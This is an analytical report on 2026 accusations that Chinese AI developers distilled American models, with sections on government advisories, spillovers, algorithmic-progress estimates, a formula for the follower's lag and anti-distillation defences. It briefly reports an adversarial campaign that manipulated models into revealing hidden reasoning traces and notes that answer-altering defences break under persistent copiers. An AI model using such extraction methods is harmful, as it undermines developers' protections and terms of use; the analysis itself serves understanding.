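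The US government took up the companies' accusations in the spring. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The State Department then cabled American diplomats, asking them to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

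The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made the dispute more urgent. Within a week Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on Anthropic's Fable model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether Moonshot had also distilled from OpenAI's models and said it was too early to tell. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported on 23 July that some researchers pointed to the lack of published evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

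Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been K3's main teacher, and the US government restricted access to it after three days. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers near the end of post-training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a company that is already collecting outputs can evidently switch to a new model quickly. Any help from Claude earlier in K3's training must have come from older models.

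### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory. It accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) give the details for each company:

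| Company | Alleged period | Alleged teachers | Models said to have benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Not reported | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models, GPT-5 variants | Step 4 |
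| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Not reported |

The DeepSeek entry can't be right for the original R1. SecureWorld lists the alleged teachers as Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 previews, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only some of the GPT-4 variants existed when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek may have trained later versions on outputs from the others, since it kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models. If DeepSeek used GPT-4 outputs for the original R1, that would not necessarily contradict what it told Nature's referees, because GPT-4 was not a reasoning model.

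The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But even at Claude Fable 5.2's official price, 10 billion output tokens would cost only $400,000, and resellers charge less, so paying for the data would hardly have changed DeepSeek's figure. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent developing the models that produced the data. That is a reasonable point about who paid for the research, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek misreported its own spending.

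The advisory's weight as evidence depends partly on whether the agencies made these findings themselves. Some of the material clearly overlaps with Anthropic's. The advisory's claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, and the skills that Moonshot allegedly targeted, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists them, closely match Anthropic's list. Caixin Global also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having championed the investigation. The agencies may well have their own intelligence, but the advisory doesn't independently confirm these points. It is the main public accusation against StepFun and Z.ai, which Anthropic's two disclosures did not mention.

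The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they offered this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

By the end of September, OpenAI took a firmer view than Brockman had in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces. The operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking into any database or stored conversations. OpenAI said the activity was "consistent with adversarial distillation" and linked a core part of it to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*,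 reported that the company offered no hard evidence for that link.

The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, less than two weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, so the campaign could have contributed at most very little to K3 as launched. It might have helped with K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, but the dates OpenAI reported don't show whether it did.

### What Chinese researchers have published

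The best evidence anyone can check comes from the Chinese side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings on 17 November. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes three of the papers:

- **November 2024:** Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
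- **April 2025:** Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on it.
- **February 2026:** Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, to help train a smaller model to do the same.

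These researchers described the work openly, which suggests they regarded it as normal. The Shanghai team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But the projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges. Only the Alibaba paper comes from a company on the advisory's list, and it concerns smaller models, so we can't infer from it how Alibaba trained its flagship.

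The government documents are similarly ambiguous. In a January 2026 policy package, eight Chinese agencies encouraged distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but they did not tell companies to distil American models. A factory that uses a large Qwen model to train a smaller one is also distilling, and it does not need permission from anyone abroad.

### The charge of a double standard

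China's commerce ministry gave its first direct answer to the accusations about K3 on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the claims had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That is a fair objection to the claim about Fable 5, but a weak one to the broader accusation, since a developer can spend months learning from a rival's older models. The ministry did not say that Moonshot had never trained on Claude.

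The day after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technical approach that developers use worldwide. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The foreign ministry also urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

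American developers borrow from Chinese ones too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American companies building products on Chinese open models, and Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to start training Inkling. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude and doesn't offer it in China. The American complaint is about permission, so lawful use of an open model is not a good example of a double standard.

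The charge of hypocrisy is stronger when it concerns the accusers' own training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded and stored millions of books. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over articles they say it scraped. SiliconANGLE (2026) described this history when Anthropic published its February counts. Both companies built their models partly from other people's work without asking, and now object when rivals use their models' output in the same way. That may be hypocritical, but the lawsuits have no bearing on whether the accusations against Moonshot and MiniMax are true.

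On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Microsoft signed even though it had investigated DeepSeek with OpenAI 18 months earlier. The White House says it makes the same distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role", but that large-scale covert distillation is unacceptable.

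### Did it happen?

The evidence varies by company. For Alibaba, there is a published paper, but it covers only small models. Anthropic and the US agencies have made detailed accusations against MiniMax and Moonshot, and OpenAI has separately accused Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported activity by DeepSeek staff, on different platforms. The American companies seem unlikely to be wrong about all of these developers, though several may have misread their own records or exaggerated them for political reasons. There is less public evidence for Anthropic's larger claim about Alibaba and the advisory's claims about StepFun and Z.ai.

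The original accusation, that DeepSeek built R1 by copying OpenAI's reasoning model, remains unproven. Nobody has published evidence for it in nearly two years, and DeepSeek has denied it to peer reviewers.

### Did it break terms or laws?

If the accusations are accurate, the companies clearly broke the terms of service. Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems on Claude without permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. Opening accounts under false identities to get around a regional ban would be another breach. The agencies also base their complaint on these terms. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes a passage that mentions violations of "U.S. AI companies' terms of use" but no statute.

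The law is much less clear. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for a court to apply. American export controls don't cover it either, according to Osmonbekov (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting on real theft, but promised nothing concrete. At least until a court rules on a case, American officials and companies that use words such as "theft" and "illicit" are therefore arguing about what the law should cover.

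### Did the outputs go into released models?

This is the hardest of the questions to answer from outside. API records show what a customer requested, but a developer may discard much of what it collects. Training on the outputs of a new teacher model can make a developer's own model worse, so some of the millions of exchanges probably went into failed experiments.

The most direct evidence concerns MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. This links the collection to a particular product but doesn't show how much of the text MiniMax used. The agencies say Moonshot did use such data, from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Fable 5 for K3, in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They have not published the basis for that claim.

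Examining the finished model doesn't settle the question either. If a Chinese model writes like ChatGPT, its developer may have trained it on stolen answers or on the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online. DeepSeek made this point about R1's base model, and it applies to every developer that trains on the web, including American ones. Telling the two apart would require the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish for R1.

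### Does it explain the narrowed gap?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position is somewhere between the two. It says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

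All of them have an interest in their answers. Chinese developers would like credit for their engineering. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and it wrote that people who didn't know about these campaigns would wrongly take China's progress as proof that the controls don't work. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to rely on the public evidence, which fits the "one factor" answer better.

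One reason is that most of the narrowing in the American lead over China on the ECI came before the campaigns the agencies describe, unless a great deal of earlier distillation went undetected. The lead had already shrunk to about 3 points by January 2025, and the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 and most of the others from mid-2025 or later. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing since then, while the frontier was moving faster, so the official's claim is more plausible as an explanation of how Chinese companies have kept up since R1 than of how they caught up.

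The differences between the companies also suggest that distillation is not the main cause. If it were, the companies that did the most of it should be closest to the frontier. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba and MiniMax made far more requests than Moonshot did, but Moonshot has the best Chinese model. This comparison is rough because the counts cover different periods and only Claude, and a company may get more from a million well-chosen requests than from ten million careless ones. Still, something other than the volume of copying must explain much of Moonshot's success.

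The amounts of text also suggest that distillation played a supporting role. A few billion tokens is a lot for post-training but far too little to pre-train a large model, so the agencies' description of distillation as "the core" of development could at most be true of post-training. Even there, Ho estimated that using a teacher model cuts the computing power needed severalfold, not tenfold.

SCSP, which supports stronger action against distillation, accepts that no one can tell from benchmark scores alone how much of Chinese models' gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering. A clearer test would be whether Chinese models fell further behind if American companies managed to cut off Chinese developers' access to American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag when Moonshot published its weights in November doesn't provide that test, because OpenAI had announced the disruption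 of the alleged Moonshot campaign only five weeks earlier, when much of the model's training was probably done.

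## How do published methods and falling costs help a follower?

A follower can match a leader's results without using the leader's model. It can learn the leader's methods from papers, published weights, new employees or just the news that something worked. It can also wait, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year, by most estimates several-fold. But the leader benefits from better methods too, so a rival with a tenth of its computing power can keep matching its old results without ever catching up. Current estimates of progress imply that, without distillation, such a rival would be 5 to 16 months behind.

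### What OpenAI revealed and what DeepSeek had to find

Economists call it a spillover when companies use knowledge that another company paid to produce. Reasoning models are a useful case because OpenAI disclosed so little about the first one. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through problems in steps. Its charts showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI also printed a few complete reasoning traces. It did not describe the algorithm, the training problems, the rewards or the underlying model.

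Rivals could still tell from this where to look. DeepSeek reported that two complex methods, scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through a tree of partial solutions, did not work well enough. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the simpler method that did. The model makes perhaps 15 attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, and software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second reward encourages the model to write out its working in a labelled section before the answer.

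The training procedure then has to decide which attempts to reinforce. The usual method trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, so that an attempt counts as good if it beats the prediction. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the second network and compares each attempt with the others in its group:

score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

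If 3 of 15 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right attempt scores +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it already had the algorithm when OpenAI's announcement showed how much this kind of training could achieve.

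If all 15 attempts fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the R1 paper, told Science News that the method therefore needs a model that already guesses fairly well. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 15 attempts, but with a 0.5% chance per attempt, that falls to about 7%. This helps explain why DeepSeek's earlier attempts with small models failed, and why a published method is much more useful to a company that has already paid for a strong base model.

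DeepSeek had such a model, V3, which cost about $6 million to train. The reasoning training added only $294,000, according to Scientific American. The $6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the full cost of R1 was higher. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming o1 started from GPT-4o.

DeepSeek then gave away far more than it had received, publishing R1's weights, the reward rules, the order of the training stages and the ideas that had failed. It also explained that R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that it fixed this by adding a reward for sticking to one language. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1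 in some way. A company that began in February 2025 could skip most of the search that DeepSeek had to do in the autumn of 2024.

### When rivals learn only that it can be done

Some spillovers need even less information. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares them to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, others know it is possible and put serious effort into repeating it. His best example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind demonstrated it in late 2020 but did not publish the details until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar program it had built knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design.

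RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2, scoring 80.3% to its 90.2% on a measure of how well a predicted shape fits the true one. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training computation as AlphaFold 2. So seven months and a rough description were enough to reproduce most of the result, and the ten-point gap presumably came from details that DeepMind had kept back.

Companies at the frontier may be faster. Ho heard a rumour that Anthropic had a working reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Even if this is true, the real delay was longer, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

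These delays are short by the standards of older industries. Edwin Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in some detail how a new product worked within about a year. The information spread through suppliers, customers, employees who changed jobs, conversations among engineers, and reverse engineering.

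A company that knows how a product works still has to spend time and money to copy it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. If AI were similar, copying would save a follower roughly a third of the cost, which is useful but far too little to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

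The saving may well be larger in AI. Mansfield's imitators rarely had a rival's complete method, let alone a free copy of the finished product, whereas anyone can download R1 and read how DeepSeek made it. Followers borrow heavily from one another this way. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K2 around a memory-saving attention design that DeepSeek had already published. Mansfield's figures are probably a better guide when the knowledge comes from a closed company, because the follower has to repeat many of the experiments.

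In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed that frontier developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, and concluded that improvements now spread mainly through employees who switch companies. This favours nearby rivals. An engineer can move from OpenAI to Anthropic without leaving San Francisco, whereas most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI.

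### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

Falling costs help even a follower that learns no secrets. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computation per dollar and better methods needed less computation.

Chips account for the smaller and better-measured part of the fall in costs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), computing performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The improvement in methods is usually called algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data. Researchers measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result.

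Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho co-wrote. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The paper used data only on the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate doesn't cover reasoning models.

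Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a main estimate of about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's own best guess was tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest serious figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI found that the least compute used to reach a given level of the Intelligence Index halved every two months.

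MIRI's approach measures what matters to a follower: how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. But the result depends on a few models whose training compute outsiders have to estimate. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought 16-fold to 26-fold a year was more reasonable, and perhaps still slightly high. Ho gives an example of how badly such calculations can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that monthly rate over a year would give a 5¹²-fold improvement, or more than 200 million-fold.

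Several of the estimates also ignore differences in what laboratories know. Ho acknowledges that one of his papers treated every laboratory as having equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. If OpenAI has better methods than a company that publishes its compute figures, a later improvement at that company may come from methods OpenAI already had, but it would appear in the data as new progress.

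### Gains that only large developers get

Training costs may fall less at a follower's own budget than the average figures suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern language model and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the modern components had each cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested cut it by less than a factor of ten, whereas the earlier research implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

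Their explanation is that the largest improvements save more computation as models get bigger. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extending such trends to the computing budgets of 2023, the researchers accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text produced 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

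In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that the part of algorithmic progress that does not depend on scale was about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or only 9% a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped smaller ones. On this account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from a few old ideas that became more valuable as budgets rose.

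This result seriously challenges the view that followers can simply wait for costs to fall, but the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more. The experiments also barely cover training data or post-training. Ho points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale, though he thinks both explanations are partly right. The result also applies more to university groups than to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which already train Transformers on a very large scale and have most of the gain from those two changes.

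### Falling prices

A follower also benefits when a finished model is cheaper to run, because this makes it cheaper to train further with reinforcement learning, which requires the model to write a huge number of attempts. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly drop to better methods.

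Other estimates of the fall in prices vary widely. Tadepalli cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Part of the difference is that prices also depend on sellers' profits and market conditions. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, though its methods had not become less efficient. Mozilla records this as the first increase in the list price of an open model.

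Although the price of reaching any fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose threefold to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Liu Debing, the chairman of Z.ai, told investors in August 2026, as reported by 吕 (2026) in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*, that he expected the price of a given level of intelligence to keep falling, while models that could do new kinds of task would still command a premium. He added that rivals soon match a lead on any single leaderboard.

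Epoch AI found that falling costs bring a frontier capability to a consumer graphics card within a year. Small models still perform worse than the leading ones. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

### Why the leader gains too

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper training does not necessarily erode a lead. Better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers afford to reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the leader, get further with the money it already spends.

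Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and some capability needs 200 units with today's methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the leader reaches the capability after about 8 months and the follower after about 33. Through the access effect, the follower has gained a capability that was once out of its reach. But by then the leader's compute is equivalent to about 2,000 of today's units, still ten times as much as the follower's. Faster progress in methods would shorten the 25-month gap but wouldn't change that ratio.

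This symmetry ends when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from further progress, while followers keep reaching the same level. A similar ceiling may explain why users who vote on short chatbot answers can barely tell American and Chinese models apart. Performance on long software projects and scientific research is far from such a ceiling, so the leader still gains from every improvement there.

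Pilz and colleagues also note that large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, both of which can widen a lead. But a leader that publishes its weights removes the cost barrier at once, because nobody has to train the model again.

### A formula for the lag

Simple algebra turns these effects into a number of months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that:

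- the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year
- the follower has 1/k as much
- distillation makes the follower's compute go d times as far

The follower's position today is d/k times the leader's. The leader was at that position L years ago, when its effective compute was smaller by a factor of G^L. Setting the two equal gives:

G^L = k/d

L = ln(k/d) ÷ ln G

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, G = 12. With a tenfold compute gap (k = 10) and no distillation (d = 1), the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years, or 11 months. If distillation triples the value of the follower's compute (d = 3), the lag falls to 6 months. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but less than tenfold, which is consistent with d = 3, though nobody has measured the saving precisely.

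The growth rate needs updating. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying that by each estimate of progress in methods gives a range of lags for k = 10:

| Estimate of progress in methods | Improvement per year | G | Lag without distillation | Lag with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 5.45 | 16 months | 9 months |
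| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | 13.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 30 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 50 | 7 months | 4 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 300 | 5 months | 2–3 months |

Most estimates of the actual lag in 2026 are between three and eight months. Either fast progress without distillation or slower progress with it could produce a lag in that range. We can't infer from a seven-month lag how much a follower relied on a leader's outputs, because Ho's tenfold rate would produce the same lag without any distillation.

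The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, so it ignores luck, management and the choice of what to train for. It also assumes that the measured progress in methods does not already include distillation, but Ho warns that it may. A distilled model appears to need little compute to train because nobody counts the compute that went into its teacher, and this inflates estimates of efficiency. The last column may therefore count some of the benefit twice in the lower rows of the table.

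Another assumption is that the follower gets every new method on the same day as the leader. Suppose instead that it learns about each one s years late. If methods improve a-fold a year, its methods are then less efficient by a factor of a^s, and the lag becomes:

L = [ln(k/d) + s × ln a] ÷ ln G

If a follower learns about new methods six months late, its extra lag is a little over two months when methods improve 2.7-fold a year, and three and a half months when they improve tenfold. This is a rough measure of how much time spillovers can save a follower. A follower that learned everything immediately would still trail by 7 to 11 months because it has less compute.

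Because the formula is logarithmic, even large differences in compute produce modest differences in time. At G = 13.5, doubling the compute gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds only about three months to the lag. To double a rival's 11-month lag through compute alone, a developer would need a hundred times the rival's compute.

### How large is the compute gap?

Tenfold is a round number, and the actual gap differs between companies. Epoch AI worked out spending for three of them from press reports and stock-market filings. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of that year, and MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months. If Z.ai and MiniMax kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, Anthropic outspent Z.ai by about 11 to 1 and MiniMax by about 22 to 1. For those gaps, the formula gives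 lags of 11 and 14 months at G = 13.5, before any distillation.

Dollars are an imperfect measure of compute because companies pay different prices for chips. Both Chinese companies also probably spent more as the year went on. The comparison leaves out Moonshot and DeepSeek, the strongest followers, so the most important gap is still unknown.

The formula gives a constant lag only if both sides' compute grows equally fast, and the leaders' appears to be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. If a follower's compute grew only as fast as the world's, its lag would lengthen by a little more than a month each year. The leaders' spending has continued to rise. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related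 infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although much of that was for serving customers, not training models.

### Do spillovers favour the follower?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that shared knowledge can make up for a tenfold compute gap. He argues that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so a follower needs spillovers that help it more than they help the leader. He sees little sign of that. Leaders read followers' papers and hire their staff, and American developers also build on Chinese open models, as Hsiao reported and as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

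Published methods still help followers more than leaders, because followers have more left to learn. OpenAI already had reasoning models when DeepSeek published R1, so the paper was much more useful to MiniMax and Alibaba than to OpenAI. Ho's point is strongest when followers invent something themselves, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, because a leader can adopt the method and run it on far more chips.

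He also argues that followers are unlikely to invent more than the leaders. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced the modern Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Testing new ideas takes compute, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scarcity does push followers to look for savings and take risks that would be too expensive in a larger training run. But a follower that only wants to stay a few months behind doesn't have to invent more than the leader.

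Ho also objects that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep moving. That is true of methods that change pre-training, but many recent advances came in post-training, which a developer can repeat on a model it already has. According to 吕, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told investors that the company made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by spending one month expanding its reinforcement learning.

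Ho's evidence from company accounts is harder to answer. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they clearly still pay for research and don't get the leaders' methods for free. We can't tell from the accounts how much more they would have spent without other people's papers, and Mansfield's imitators also paid about two-thirds of the original cost.

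To check the size of the effect, Ho cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. He admits the figure isn't directly comparable. Market value depends on profits, and a rival's research can help a company technically while taking away its customers, so the figure may understate how much knowledge passed between them.

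R1 is the main reason to think Ho's argument has exceptions, as he accepts. With a tenfold compute gap, the formula predicts a lag of 7 to 11 months at central rates of progress. In November 2024, a little over two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek released an early version of R1 and reported that it performed about as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH. The formula assumes smooth progress, and reasoning models were a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as an improvement as large as the Transformer on some benchmarks, and Ho puts the early gain at roughly tenfold on some tests of science and mathematics. The new training was also still cheap, costing DeepSeek $294,000, so having fewer chips mattered less than usual. Once the leaders had spent a year scaling up reinforcement learning, a follower needed far more compute to repeat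 their work. Spillovers therefore help most in the first months after a breakthrough, when followers mainly lack the idea and the leader has not yet had time to scale it up with its larger supply of chips.

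## Can a developer sell access to a model and stop rivals training on it?

A developer can make copying slower and more expensive, but rivals can train on any answer good enough to sell. The most promising defences in 2026 were hiding the model's reasoning and looking for suspicious groups of accounts. Methods that alter the answers mostly failed when researchers tested them against a slightly more persistent copier. American law has given developers little help so far. If these defences removed part of the benefit of copying, they would probably lengthen a lead by one or two months. Ending copying entirely might add three to five months.

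### Why a useful answer is also training data

When a mathematician asks a model to prove a theorem, the steps of the proof are both what the mathematician is paying for and what a rival would want to train on. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example to argue that a provider can't protect individual answers in general. Leaving out steps would hurt the mathematician as well as the rival, and honest users would switch to a competitor whose model was easier to use.

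A rival can also train on answers to other people's questions. Companies that resell access to American models pass the requests and answers through their own servers, so they could keep copies and sell them. People also post conversations online, which is how the first imitators of ChatGPT got much of their training text. These conversations come from customers using the model for their own problems, so the developer would see nothing unusual in its records.

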